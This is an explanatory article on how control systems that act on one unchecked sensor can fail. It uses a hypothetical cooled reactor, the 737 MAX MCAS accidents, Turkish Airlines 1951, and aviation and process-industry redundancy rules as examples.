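# Single-sensor dependence in automated control and the case for redundant inputs

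## What it means to act on one measurement

Automatic control uses instruments and powered equipment to keep a machine or an industrial process in a desired state without a person continually adjusting it. A thermostat does this for a room, and a chemical plant's control system does it for hundreds of temperatures, pressures and flows at once. All such systems depend on measurements, and many depend on a single measurement for each quantity they control. Engineers can call this single-sensor dependence, meaning that the system acts on one reading that nothing checks before the equipment moves.

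Relying on a single sensor is cheap, common and usually harmless, but it can be lethal. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, erroneous data from one sensor activated a function that pushed the aircraft's nose down, according to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020).

### From sensor to valve

McMillan, in *Essentials of Modern Measurements and Final Elements in the Process Industry*, calls field measurements "the only window into what is really happening in a process". A measurement passes through several devices before it reaches the equipment. First, a sensing element turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal. A thermocouple, for instance, is a junction of two different metals that produces a few thousandths of a volt, depending on its temperature. A transmitter then converts that voltage into a standard signal, most often a current between 4 milliamps (mA),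 for the bottom of the measuring range, and 20 mA, for the top.

The controller converts the current back into a temperature and subtracts it from the set point, the value that the operators want. The difference is the error, *e*. A typical controller then computes its output *u* from the size of the error and from how long the error has lasted:

*u* = *K* (*e* + (1/*T*) ∫ *e* d*t*)

Here *K* is the gain, which sets how strongly the controller responds, and *T* is the integral time, which sets how quickly a lasting error builds up further response. McMillan notes that most loops omit a third term, for the error's rate of change. The output goes to an actuator, the device that moves something physical. In the process industry this is nearly always a valve or a pump drive that changes a flow. The flow changes the temperature, the thermocouple responds, and its signal returns to the controller,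 which is why engineers call the arrangement a loop.

A measurement is unvoted when the system acts on it without comparing it with any other source. This can happen even when a vessel has several instruments. A second thermometer that only feeds a display leaves the control measurement unvoted. So does a standby transmitter that takes over when the first one signals a fault, because the system does not compare the two before then. Lundteigen (2026) similarly notes in *Safety Instrumented Systems* that standby controllers improve uptime, but the configuration is still a single one from a safety standpoint.

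### Detected failures and valid but wrong readings

Early electronic instruments used zero current for the bottom of the range, so a dead wire looked exactly like a genuine zero reading. Starting the range at 4 mA fixed that, because a current of zero now means something has broken.

The process-industry association NAMUR built on this idea in its recommendation NE 43. In the 2003 edition, whose limits appear in Beckhoff's *NAMUR basic information*, a current between 3.8 and 20.5 mA is a measurement, while 3.6 mA or less, or 21 mA or more, is a failure signal. The later edition, according to NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021), mainly adds a safety margin for signal detection and rules for how devices behave as they start up. A transmitter that finds a broken thermocouple wire can therefore force its output out of the measuring range. This is a detected failure, meaning that the instrument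 or its electronics report the fault. The controller can then respond as its engineers chose in advance, such as by freezing the valve and sounding an alarm.

When a reading is wrong but still within the valid range, only a comparison with something else can reveal the error. A thermocouple may drift as it ages. A technician may enter the wrong measuring range, or leave the probe half out of its pocket so that it measures something cooler than the process. In each case the current stays well within the 4–20 mA range, so the electronics still mark the reading as good.

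Schulze and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Failure Modes, Effects and Diagnostic Analysis*, estimate failure rates for one industrial transmitter, component by component. They count a failure as dangerous if it corrupts the reading by more than 2% of the measuring range. For the transmitter alone, they estimate 401 dangerous failures per billion hours that the system can detect and 82 that it cannot. A thermocouple on an extension wire, in gentle conditions, adds 180 open circuits, which the transmitter detects, plus 10 short circuits and 10 cases of drift, which it does not. Of the total, 581 are detected and 102 are not, so about 15% of dangerous failures pass as good readings. The 85% detected is within the range of 70 to 90% that Lundteigen gives as typical for sensors in safety systems.

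For one loop, 102 failures per billion hours is about one every 1,100 years, so an engineer looking at a single loop would understandably not worry. McMillan estimates, however, that a continuous plant with 1,000 online measurements has around 200 temperature measurements. If all 200 used this equipment, the plant could expect an undetected false temperature every five or six years, or every three or four in harsher conditions. These estimates cover only random hardware failure, not errors such as a wrongly entered range or a badly seated probe.

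The two kinds of failure differ most when a machine reads the signal. A person who sees a gauge drop 15 degrees in a minute may tap the glass or check another gauge, but a controller calculates how far the reading is from the setpoint and moves the valve, unless somebody has programmed a check. Because the controller is part of a feedback loop, a wrong reading makes it move equipment wrongly, in the direction that brings the reading closer to the setpoint.

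### A cooled reactor

A hypothetical reactor runs a chemical reaction that gives off heat and should stay at 85 °C. One temperature transmitter with a range of 0 to 200 °C feeds a controller, which opens a cooling-water valve when the reactor is too hot and closes it when it is too cold. At 85 °C the transmitter sends 10.8 mA, and the valve is half open.

When the transmitter's reading drops to 70 °C while the true temperature is still 85 °C, its current falls to 9.6 mA, a normal value. The controller computes an error of 15 °C, or 7.5% of the range, and reduces the cooling. With a gain of 2, it immediately closes the valve by 15 percentage points. With an integral time of ten minutes, it closes the valve by another 15 points every ten minutes while the error lasts. If the reading stays at 70 °C, the valve is fully shut after about 23 minutes, while the reaction is still producing heat.

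Suppose instead that the transmitter still follows the temperature but always reads 15 °C low. This fault looks milder and is harder to spot. As the reactor warms, the reading climbs too, and the control error reaches zero when the display shows 85 °C and the contents are at 100 °C. Operators see a brief dip that the controller seems to have handled well. But the reactor may not settle at 100 °C. By a common rule of thumb, reaction rates double with every 10 °C, so with plenty of reactant left the contents could give off almost three times as much heat as before. The cooling might not keep up even with the valve wide open.

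*Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006), Los Alamos National Laboratory's guidance for its own engineers, describes a temperature loop in which air pressure carries the signal and high temperature is the danger. A full or partial loss of the signal has the same effect as a low temperature, so the controller lets the process heat up and the high-temperature alarm does not sound. Adding a low-signal alarm catches only an abrupt loss. If the signal fades gradually, the controller compensates by letting the temperature rise, so the signal never gets low enough to trigger the alarm.

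LANL recommends a second alarm circuit that connects directly to the sensor. This would expose a failing transmitter but not an ageing thermocouple, since both circuits would carry the same false value. The closer to the start of the measurement chain a second channel separates from the first, the more faults it can expose.

### Control, protection and authority

The reactor's temperature controller performs a control function, which is automation that runs the process continuously. A protective function is separate automation that acts only when the process reaches a dangerous limit, for example by stopping the feed and shutting the plant down. *Introductory Topics* (Lundteigen, 2026) illustrates the difference with a reactor tank that has two pressure transmitters, one for the process controller and its control valve and the other for a safety controller and a shutdown valve.

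The protection system has its own sensor because it may have to respond to a failure of the control system. If the cooled reactor's shutdown system took its temperature from the control transmitter, it would also receive 70 °C and do nothing.

Some systems cannot separate control functions from safety functions. Lundteigen's examples are railway signalling and machinery, where safety functions are part of normal operation and a failure of that operation can cause an immediate loss of safety. These systems have no separate backup, so the control function itself has to meet the safety requirements.

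Authority is how far, how fast and how often an automatic function may move the equipment it controls. The reactor's controller has full authority over its cooling valve, since it can close it completely. Fit a mechanical stop that keeps the valve at least 30% open, and the same false reading can cut the cooling only from 50% to 30%. The sensor is no better than it was, but its errors can now do less. (Whether 30% is enough to hold the reactor is a question for a heat calculation, and the answer may well be no.)

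The other approach is to give the system another value to compare with the reading. Physical redundancy means using extra instruments to measure the same quantity. A second transmitter can reveal a disagreement, and with three, a voting rule can override one that disagrees with the other two. Analytical redundancy means checking a sensor against a value calculated from other measurements or from known behaviour. In the reactor, the flow of cooling water and the rise in its temperature show how much heat is leaving the vessel, and a real drop to 70 °C should affect those measurements too.

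Single-sensor dependence is harder to spot in a learned controller than in a conventional loop, where the wiring diagram shows which measurement drives the valve. A learned controller's response to its inputs comes from training on data, and no engineer writes it down. The controller may take in eight measurements and still depend almost entirely on one that was the most useful during training, even though nobody chose that dependence.

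### Why most loops run on one transmitter

Most industrial control loops run on one transmitter. Lundteigen writes that redundancy is a standard design principle in safety systems but is less common in control systems unless it is needed to keep the plant available. Cost is part of the reason. Every additional instrument needs a place on the vessel, wiring and regular calibration, and can break. Emerson's *Dual Purpose Transmitters in Safety Functions and Basic Process Control* describes a refinery project that aimed to avoid installing four transmitters for one variable, three for the protective function and only one for the control loop.

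Instruments have also improved. McMillan writes that a modern differential-pressure transmitter takes ten years to drift as far as an older analogue one drifted in a year. Slower drift is a valid argument for needing fewer instruments, though it applies more to the transmitter than to a separate thermocouple ageing in hot process fluid.

Engineers who defend a single transmitter on safety grounds usually point to the system around it. The loop often has little authority, so the worst it can do is spoil a batch or waste some steam. Many processes, such as heating a large vessel of liquid, are also slow enough to leave time to step in. But that time only helps if something reveals the fault. An operator has a decent chance of noticing a reading that stays stuck for twenty-three minutes, but a steady offset that the controller has already masked could last for weeks.

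Operators are the next line of defence, and plants may rely on them too much. Lundteigen points out that operators responding to an alarm often use information from the control system, so their response is not fully independent of it. At the cooled reactor, the operator's screen and the controller share one transmitter. An attentive operator might notice that the cooling valve is closing for no apparent reason, or that the pressure is slowly rising, but would be making the comparison that the automation lacks from memory and among many other duties.

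Independent protection is the strongest of the usual reasons for relying on one measurement. If a separate sensor can shut the reactor down in time, through its own logic and its own valve, then an error in the control transmitter, however large, leads only to some lost production. This argument holds only if the protection really is separate and fast enough, and it does not apply to systems that have no safe way to stop.

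The cooled reactor has little defence against a false reading beyond a fairly slow process. Its controller can close the valve completely, its operators see the same false reading, and it has no protective function. Few people would accept one transmitter there. Many real loops have two or three of these defences in partial form. Whether one sensor is enough for them is much less obvious, and depends on which of the defences are essential.

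## Working out what a false reading could make the system do

Whether one sensor is enough depends first on how much harm a false reading could do. The failure rate also matters but means little on its own. A rate of one undetected failure in a thousand years is easily low enough for a control loop that can only spoil a batch, but perhaps not for one that can burst a vessel.

Engineers can work out the harm in six steps:

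1. List everything that uses the reading, including the displays and alarms that people would rely on to spot a fault.
2. Assume that the reading is wrong in the most harmful direction while the electronics still mark it as good.
3. Assume that this happens at the worst moment.
4. Follow the resulting commands until the equipment reaches a limit, noting how far and how fast it moves.
5. Ask whether the command can come back after somebody has undone it, and how many times.
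6. Rate the outcome as if nobody steps in promptly. Only then consider what a person could realistically do.

In the cooled reactor, a false low reading is the harmful one because it makes the controller close the cooling valve. A false reading of 70 °C took about 23 minutes to do this, but a lower reading can do it much faster. With a gain of 2, an error of 50 °C (a quarter of the range) moves the valve by 50 percentage points, so any reading of 35 °C or less shuts the half-open valve at once. A reading of 35 °C is also a valid signal, at 6.8 mA. The fault is most dangerous when the vessel holds the most unreacted material. If an operator opens the valve by hand and then returns the loop to automatic, the controller closes it again.

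A reading that is too high can also be dangerous because it makes the controller overcool the vessel, which slows the reaction. If the feed keeps running, unreacted material builds up, and it can all react at once when the vessel warms.

### Severity classes

Aircraft manufacturers work this out in a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways a function can go wrong and grades each by its effect. The requirements for equipment, crew procedures and training depend on the grade, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

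Failures that affect safety fall into four grades, and the worse the grade, the rarer the failure has to be. A minor failure is little more than a nuisance. A major failure reduces the crew's control of the aircraft, removes some redundancy or adds to the workload, but the flight should still end safely. A hazardous failure cuts the safety margins so far, or loads the crew so heavily, that the pilots may no longer do their jobs reliably, and it may kill or seriously injure a few people on board. A catastrophic failure would probably kill many of the occupants, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

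### What MCAS was for

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down in both 737 MAX accidents, began as a fix for a handling problem. In 2011 Boeing chose to put larger, more efficient engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so the engines had to go further forward and higher.

This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). (The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is harsh on Boeing throughout.) A wing stalls, losing lift, if the angle of attack grows too large. In one tight test turn, pilots pulling back on the control column felt the resistance slacken, but the rules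 require a smooth response. Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings. When that did not solve the problem, it turned to software.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally raise and lower the nose with the elevator, a hinged surface on the stabilizer's back edge that moves with the control column. They also trim the aircraft, which means tilting the whole stabilizer with an electric motor so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. The stabilizer is larger than the elevator, so if it tilts far enough, the elevator cannot counteract it.

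As delivered, MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down, and when the angle fell again, it moved the stabilizer back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the angle reading was still high, MCAS trimmed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.

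The aircraft carried two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one per flight and alternated between them, so it never compared the two readings. These sensors are exposed to birds and ground equipment. The House Committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that failed or had to be repaired, replaced or adjusted.

In its first form, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and it needed two conditions: a high angle of attack and a high G-force, the extra load that a hard turn puts on an aircraft. Then test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. The delivered version, as the NTSB describes it, had no G-force condition, a check the design lost at about the time Boeing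 raised the limit. With that check, a false angle of attack alone could not have triggered MCAS in level flight.

Applying the six steps to the delivered version of MCAS shows that a falsely high reading is the harmful one, since a falsely low reading only leaves MCAS idle. The worst moment is shortly after takeoff, when the pilots have retracted the flaps and are still flying by hand close to the ground. A full command moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds.

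The system can also repeat the command without limit. The FAA found that MCAS reset each time a pilot released the trim switch, even after a brief press. Each new command then moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. If a pilot only taps the switch between two commands, together they move the stabilizer almost 5 degrees, about eight times the original limit. In simulator tests for the Indonesian investigation, the column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter.

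The same sensor feeds the stall warning and helps correct the airspeed and altitude on one pilot's display. A false angle therefore sets off several warnings at once, none of which indicates a problem with the stabilizer. The outcome is catastrophic unless someone intervenes promptly.

### Why Boeing rated the fault "major"

Boeing's own assessment gave a milder rating of "major" to the hazard of MCAS using its full authority to move the stabilizer without cause in the normal range of flight. Pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after the 2016 change, and the rating stayed the same. According to the House Committee, a "major" rating was not severe enough to require redundant features such as a second sensor.

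The rating depended on how pilots would respond. The NTSB lists four assumptions:

- Pilots would readily recognize the movement and could counter it by using the controls in the normal way.
- This would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to trim away any heavy force on the column.
- They would follow the emergency procedures that they had memorized.

The relevant procedure was for a runaway stabilizer, in which the trim motor runs when it should not. The pilots hold the column firmly and switch off the autopilot. They then flip two cutout switches that disconnect the motor, and trim with a hand wheel. Boeing used the same assumptions on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance.

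The House Committee reports that this guidance presumed pilots would recognize a runaway and deal with it within four seconds. The stabilizer moves about a quarter of a degree per second, or only one degree in four seconds, so this assumption removes more than half of MCAS's authority from the analysis.

Boeing had evidence that some pilots would be slower. In a 2012 simulator test, one pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted to a runaway during a tight turn in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic, because he could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding. An engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the rating to catastrophic, assuming that not all pilots would react in time. Boeing instead rated the failure in that manoeuvre as hazardous, given pilot training and teamwork. It repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents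 between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that the FAA ever received it.

Engineers also asked about the single sensor and the repetition. In December 2015, one of them wrote, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures with the MCAS implementation". In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the angle of attack was faulty, and a colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. That could be true only of a detected failure, because a wrong reading that the system accepted as valid would not trigger a shutdown.

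In the same month, a test pilot found that MCAS was undoing his trim inputs. A colleague doubted that this was a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Boeing judged that repeated activation was no worse than a single activation, which is true only if the pilot fully reverses each movement before the next. The programme's chief project engineer later told committee staff that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a slow pilot response could be catastrophic.

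Most pilots knew even less. On the day in March 2016 that managers approved the larger authority, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the crew manual. The FAA official, unaware of the change, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it either. Boeing's chief executive later said the aim was to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft, without teaching them system details. Shorter manuals have some merit, but Boeing was relying on pilots to diagnose a function most of them had never heard of.

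A design can still count on its pilots, as every airliner's does. Crews repeatedly practise engine failures on takeoff in simulators that reproduce the noises and warnings of a real one, so there is good evidence about how they will respond. The evidence about how they would respond to an MCAS failure was much weaker. Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabilizer but left out the other warnings that a faulty sensor would cause. An international panel of regulators, which the committee quotes, found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times.

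### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement, which read about 21 degrees too high. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes the first flight with the fault, to Jakarta that evening, which the crew survived. The captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started at takeoff and ran for about 96 minutes. The captain compared the displays, worked out that his own was wrong and handed control to the first officer.

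Then the nose began to drop. After three automatic trim movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back, and the captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on a few minutes later, the automatic trimming resumed almost at once. He turned the motor off again, and the crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming with the hand wheel.

This flight only weakly supports Boeing's assumptions. The crew found the right procedure without knowing about MCAS, but they also had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, who told the captain that the aircraft was diving. The flight recorder shows that the trimming stopped more than two minutes after the captain had radioed an urgency call, far longer than the four seconds Boeing had assumed a crew would need to respond.

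The same aircraft left Jakarta the next morning as flight 610, with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel lifted, and the two pilots' displays soon showed different speeds and altitudes. About two minutes later, at roughly 2,000 feet, the flaps came fully up and the stabilizer trimmed nose-down for ten seconds. The captain trimmed the nose back up and had the flaps extended again. The extended flaps kept MCAS inactive, but the pilots could not have known this because neither the manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. After about two minutes the flaps came up again, and the voice recorder captured no discussion of it.

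MCAS then activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. A full MCAS command took off about 2.5 trim units, but the captain repeatedly countered it with his trim switches and mostly kept the stabilizer between 5 and 6 units, near its takeoff setting of 6.6. Meanwhile, the first officer searched for the unreliable airspeed checklist and read it aloud. Just over a minute before the crash, the captain asked the first officer to take control.

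The first officer started with the trim at 5.4 units. KNKT gives the sequence that followed:

| Time (UTC) | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Lowest trim position reported (units) | Force on column (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 | not given |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 1 s, then 4 s | 2.9 | 65 |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 93 |

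In total, the automation trimmed the nose down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for 10. At 23:31:46 the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet per minute. The recording ended eight seconds later, and everyone on board died.

KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate, but it also criticized people at the airline. The first officer did not carry out the memorized steps for unreliable airspeed when the captain asked for them, and the captain did not check. Later, the captain handed over control without telling the first officer how much trimming the aircraft needed, and the first officer, busy with the checklist, had not been following the trimming. Both men's training records noted weaknesses, and the captain's were in crew coordination.

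The previous evening's captain had logged the disagreeing speeds and altitudes, but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches. A fuller log entry might well have kept the aircraft on the ground. Faulty speed and altitude indications had also kept recurring over several days while engineers kept releasing the aircraft to fly. The airline classed a fault as repetitive if it occurred twice in 30 days, but its maintenance company required three occurrences. These are real failings, but they are ordinary ones that a hazard assessment has to allow for.

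### Ethiopian 302

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had more information than the Lion Air crew. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA had told operators that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, and that pilots should respond by using the cutout switches.

On 10 March 2019, seconds after the aircraft lifted off from Addis Ababa, its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. The captain's stick shaker started. He tried three times to engage the autopilot and succeeded once, but it soon disengaged. With the flaps up and the pilots flying by hand, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. SKYbrary, an aviation-safety site, reports in its summary of the Ethiopian investigation (*B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*) that the stabilizer went from 4.6 units to 2.1.

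The captain trimmed back only part of the way. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS activated again and took the trim to 0.4. He trimmed back up to 2.3 with the first officer's help, and the crew then used the cutout switches, so the next MCAS command had no effect on the trim.

So the crew had done what Boeing's assessment relied on, but by then the stabilizer was at half its original setting. The cutout switches disconnect the pilots' electric trim as well as the automatic trim, so the pilots could trim only with the hand wheel. The investigators concluded that turning it would have taken too much force and time. The engines were still at takeoff thrust. For about two and a half minutes the pilots pulled on their columns while the speed rose from about 305 knots to above the aircraft's 340-knot limit.

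The recorder then shows two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests somebody had turned the switches back on. These inputs raised the trim by only 0.2 units. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and lowered it to 1.0 units. The nose dropped to 40 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft hit the ground six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

The Ethiopian report named MCAS and its false input as the only probable cause. US and French investigators objected, according to SKYbrary. The NTSB responded that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures, and that poor use of electric trim and thrust was also a cause. It added that the airline had not prepared its pilots to apply the new instructions. The French agency, BEA, pointed to mistakes made before MCAS activated: the crew did not carry out the procedures for an approaching stall or unreliable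 airspeed, and the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot.

The NTSB represents the country that built the aircraft, and the Ethiopian bureau represents the country whose airline flew it, so both have a stake in the dispute. The recorded data support parts of both accounts. More trim before the cutout, or less thrust, would probably have saved the flight. But the dispute matters much more for assigning blame than for designing the next system. Three crews faced this fault, and each responded differently. The NTSB itself observed in 2019 that none of them responded as Boeing had assumed.

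### How much a second sensor would have changed

A comparison with the right-hand sensor would have shown a difference of about 21 degrees on one accident flight and about 59 degrees on the other. Both differences were far too large to miss, and MCAS could have stayed inactive. The lack of this comparison was therefore decisive in both crashes, and Boeing later added it in its redesign.

Besides the reliance on a single sensor, the FAA treated the repeated commands, the accumulating stabilizer movement and the dependence on a timely crew response as separate faults, and it required Boeing to correct them all.

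If Boeing had kept the single sensor but allowed only one activation, the Lion Air captain would have trimmed back once, two minutes into the flight. The cockpit would still have been noisy, but the aircraft would have been controllable. The Ethiopian crew would probably still have faced a heavy column, but the system would not have issued its second and fourth commands.

Keeping the original 0.6-degree limit would have helped less than it seems if the commands could still repeat. Four uncorrected commands would add up to 2.4 degrees, almost the same as one command of the later version. Authority has to include the total movement, because a limit on each command doesn't restrict the total unless the number of commands is also limited.

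The assumptions about pilots kept the hazard rating at "major" during the safety assessment, and that rating allowed the system to rely on a single sensor. A more cautious rating would have forced Boeing to reconsider the sensor, the system's authority, or both.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker based on the Boeing 767. The tanker's MCAS receives data from at least two angle-of-attack sensors, moves the stabilizer only once per activation and has less power to push the nose down. Pilots can cancel it by pulling back on the stick, which most people would do anyway when the nose drops, according to the House Committee's comparison of the two designs. Even if a false reading activated MCAS on the tanker, it could do only limited harm.

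Extra sensors also don't protect against faults elsewhere in the system. While reviewing the MAX, Boeing and the FAA found an extremely unlikely failure of the flight control computer that could also make the stabilizer run away, and that also required a timely response from the pilots.

### Turkish Airlines 1951

A false reading can cause deaths even when it feeds a far more modest function than MCAS. On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951 was approaching Amsterdam with an older model of Boeing 737. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. The autothrottle, which sets engine power, used the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left reported a fault. At about 1,950 feet, the left altimeter gave a height of minus 8 feet and reported no fault. The autothrottle reduced the engines to idle, as it is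 designed to do just above a runway.

The crew did not notice in time. The Dutch Safety Board found that the aircraft had joined its descent path from above and needed to lose height and speed, so idle power looked normal at first. The autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the path as the aircraft slowed. When the stick shaker went off at about 460 feet, the first officer pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain then took over, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back to idle. The aircraft stalled too low to recover. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots in the cockpit.

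A reduction in power is undramatic and easy for a pilot to override. In cruise, the crew would have had thousands of feet in which to notice it. On this approach, they expected low power and had little height to spare, and the command returned after the first officer had overridden it.

Giving the autothrottle less authority would not have helped much, because it has to be able to bring the engines to idle for landing. The Dutch investigators criticized the pilots for not monitoring their speed and for continuing an approach they should have abandoned, and both criticisms seem fair. But the right altimeter was working throughout, and comparing it with the left one would have exposed an error of almost 2,000 feet while the aircraft still had plenty of height and speed.

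## When the rules allow a single sensor

No general rule in aviation, chemical processing or nuclear power forbids a system from acting on one sensor. Each industry identifies the functions that must survive a failure and leaves designers fairly free with the rest. Industries choose these functions differently, so a design that is legal in a refinery could be illegal in an airliner.

### Airliners

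For large airliners certified in the United States, the main text is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) amended it with effect from September 2024. The rule sets a permitted likelihood for each severity grade, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document without legal force, gives rough numbers:

| Severity | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour | May a single failure cause it? |
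|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Probable | about 1 in 1,000 or less | Yes |
| Major | Remote | about 1 in 100,000 or less | Yes, if it is rare enough |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | about 1 in 10 million or less | Yes, if it is rare enough |
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | about 1 in a billion or less | No |

A remote failure may happen several times over the working lives of a number of aircraft of the same type, while an extremely improbable one should never happen to any of them.

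If the failure of one sensor could bring down the aircraft, the design is illegal, even if the manufacturer can prove that the sensor fails only once in ten billion hours. Designers have to assume that any single part can fail on any flight. The FAA exempts only failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would dismiss as unrealistic, and it does not accept a probability calculation as proof that a failure is unrealistic.

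This is stricter than necessary if the failure rates are right, but nobody can measure rates that low. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and the FAA concedes that component failure data are usually not precise enough for accurate estimates.

The FAA also treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If a repair shop could miscalibrate both of an aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors in the same way, having two sensors would not be enough to satisfy the rule.

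The rules can allow a single sensor if its failure is classified as less than catastrophic. The guidance describes how a manufacturer can show that major failures are remote in a complex system without redundancy. A reasoned argument is usually enough, sometimes supported by failure rates.

The cooled reactor's thermocouple and transmitter give a sense of scale. Their estimated 102 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours is about one in 10 million per hour. An aircraft sensor that good would beat the limit for a major failure a hundredfold and roughly meet the limit for a hazardous one. (A sensor that sticks out into the airstream, where birds can hit it, would probably do worse.)

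### Why a "major" rating let MCAS use one sensor

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS command as major in normal flight, so the rules allowed a single sensor as long as its failures were rare enough. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a single sensor, however rarely it failed. The FAA certified the MAX before the 2024 amendment, but the severity grades and the principle that no single failure may be catastrophic were already decades old.

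Boeing made two errors, one in the wiring and an earlier one in the rating. The rating error is more worrying because every later step in the rules depends on the rating, so a company can follow those steps correctly and still build a dangerous aircraft.

The 2024 guidance makes this mistake harder to repeat. A manufacturer that relies on the crew must verify that the aircraft gives the warning, that pilots will recognize it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. It must also consider what happens if they act late or not at all. Crew action can still justify a less severe rating, but the FAA warns against using it "in lieu of appropriate system design".

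The FAA also considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. A manufacturer therefore cannot calculate the risk by multiplying a sensor's failure rate by a small probability that the pilots respond badly. If it cannot validate an important assumption, it should build extra caution into the analysis or the design. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds would have been hard to validate, since one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten.

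The guidance also lists sensors that feed several systems as a possible common cause of failure, and it warns that failures rated minor or major on their own can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. Both points fit MCAS closely. On the MAX, rating the stabilizer movement separately from the false warnings overlooks the fact that the crew faced both at once.

The rating still involves judgement. A manufacturer may rely on pilots to overcome a failure if an evaluation shows they can do so without exceptional skill or strength. But the guidance now places more emphasis on documenting the expected response times, so that people outside the company can challenge them.

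### Hidden failures

A second sensor gives no protection if it has already failed and no one knows. The FAA calls a failure latent if nothing detects or announces it when it occurs. Before the 2024 amendment, the regulations did not prevent certification of an aircraft on which a latent failure and one more failure could cause a catastrophe.

A function may have two sensors and a monitor that switches the function off when they disagree. While the monitor works, one false reading does no harm. If the monitor has silently failed, the function again depends on one sensor, and the next false reading reaches the controls.

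The amended rule tells manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures where practical, and otherwise to keep them as short as practical. There is an exception for systems that would still meet the limits for hazardous and catastrophic failures with the latent failure already present. When two failures could together cause a catastrophe, and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer has to show that:

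- adding more fault tolerance is impractical;
- once one failure is hidden in the system, the chance of the rest happening is still remote, or about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour;
- the combined probability that the relevant hidden failures are present is no more than 1 in 1,000.

The overall limit of one in a billion still applies, so the last two conditions trade off against each other. If the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having failed, the sensor may fail no more than about once in a million hours. If the sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that the monitor has failed must be 1 in 10,000 or less.

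This determines how often somebody has to check the monitor. To estimate the probability that the monitor has failed unnoticed, the FAA accepts multiplying its failure rate by the time the failure could stay hidden. For a monitor that fails silently once in a million hours, that probability reaches 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 hours, so it needs a check at least every 1,000 hours. The FAA prefers a self-test at power-up, or a check before the first flight of the day, to a maintenance task at long intervals.

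### Process plants

Engineers at a chemical plant first study what could go wrong and how often. If the risk is too high, they add protective functions to reduce it. The international standard for this process, IEC 61511 (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2017), calls these safety instrumented functions and gives each one a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, depending on how much risk it has to remove.

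The standard also sets a minimum hardware fault tolerance, the number of device failures a function can have and still work. In the table below, the reliability bands come from Lundteigen and the minimums from a reference chart by the instrument maker PR electronics. Low demand means the plant needs the function once a year or less.

| SIL | Chance of failing when needed (low demand) | Minimum fault tolerance, low demand | Minimum fault tolerance, high demand or continuous |
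|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 2 |

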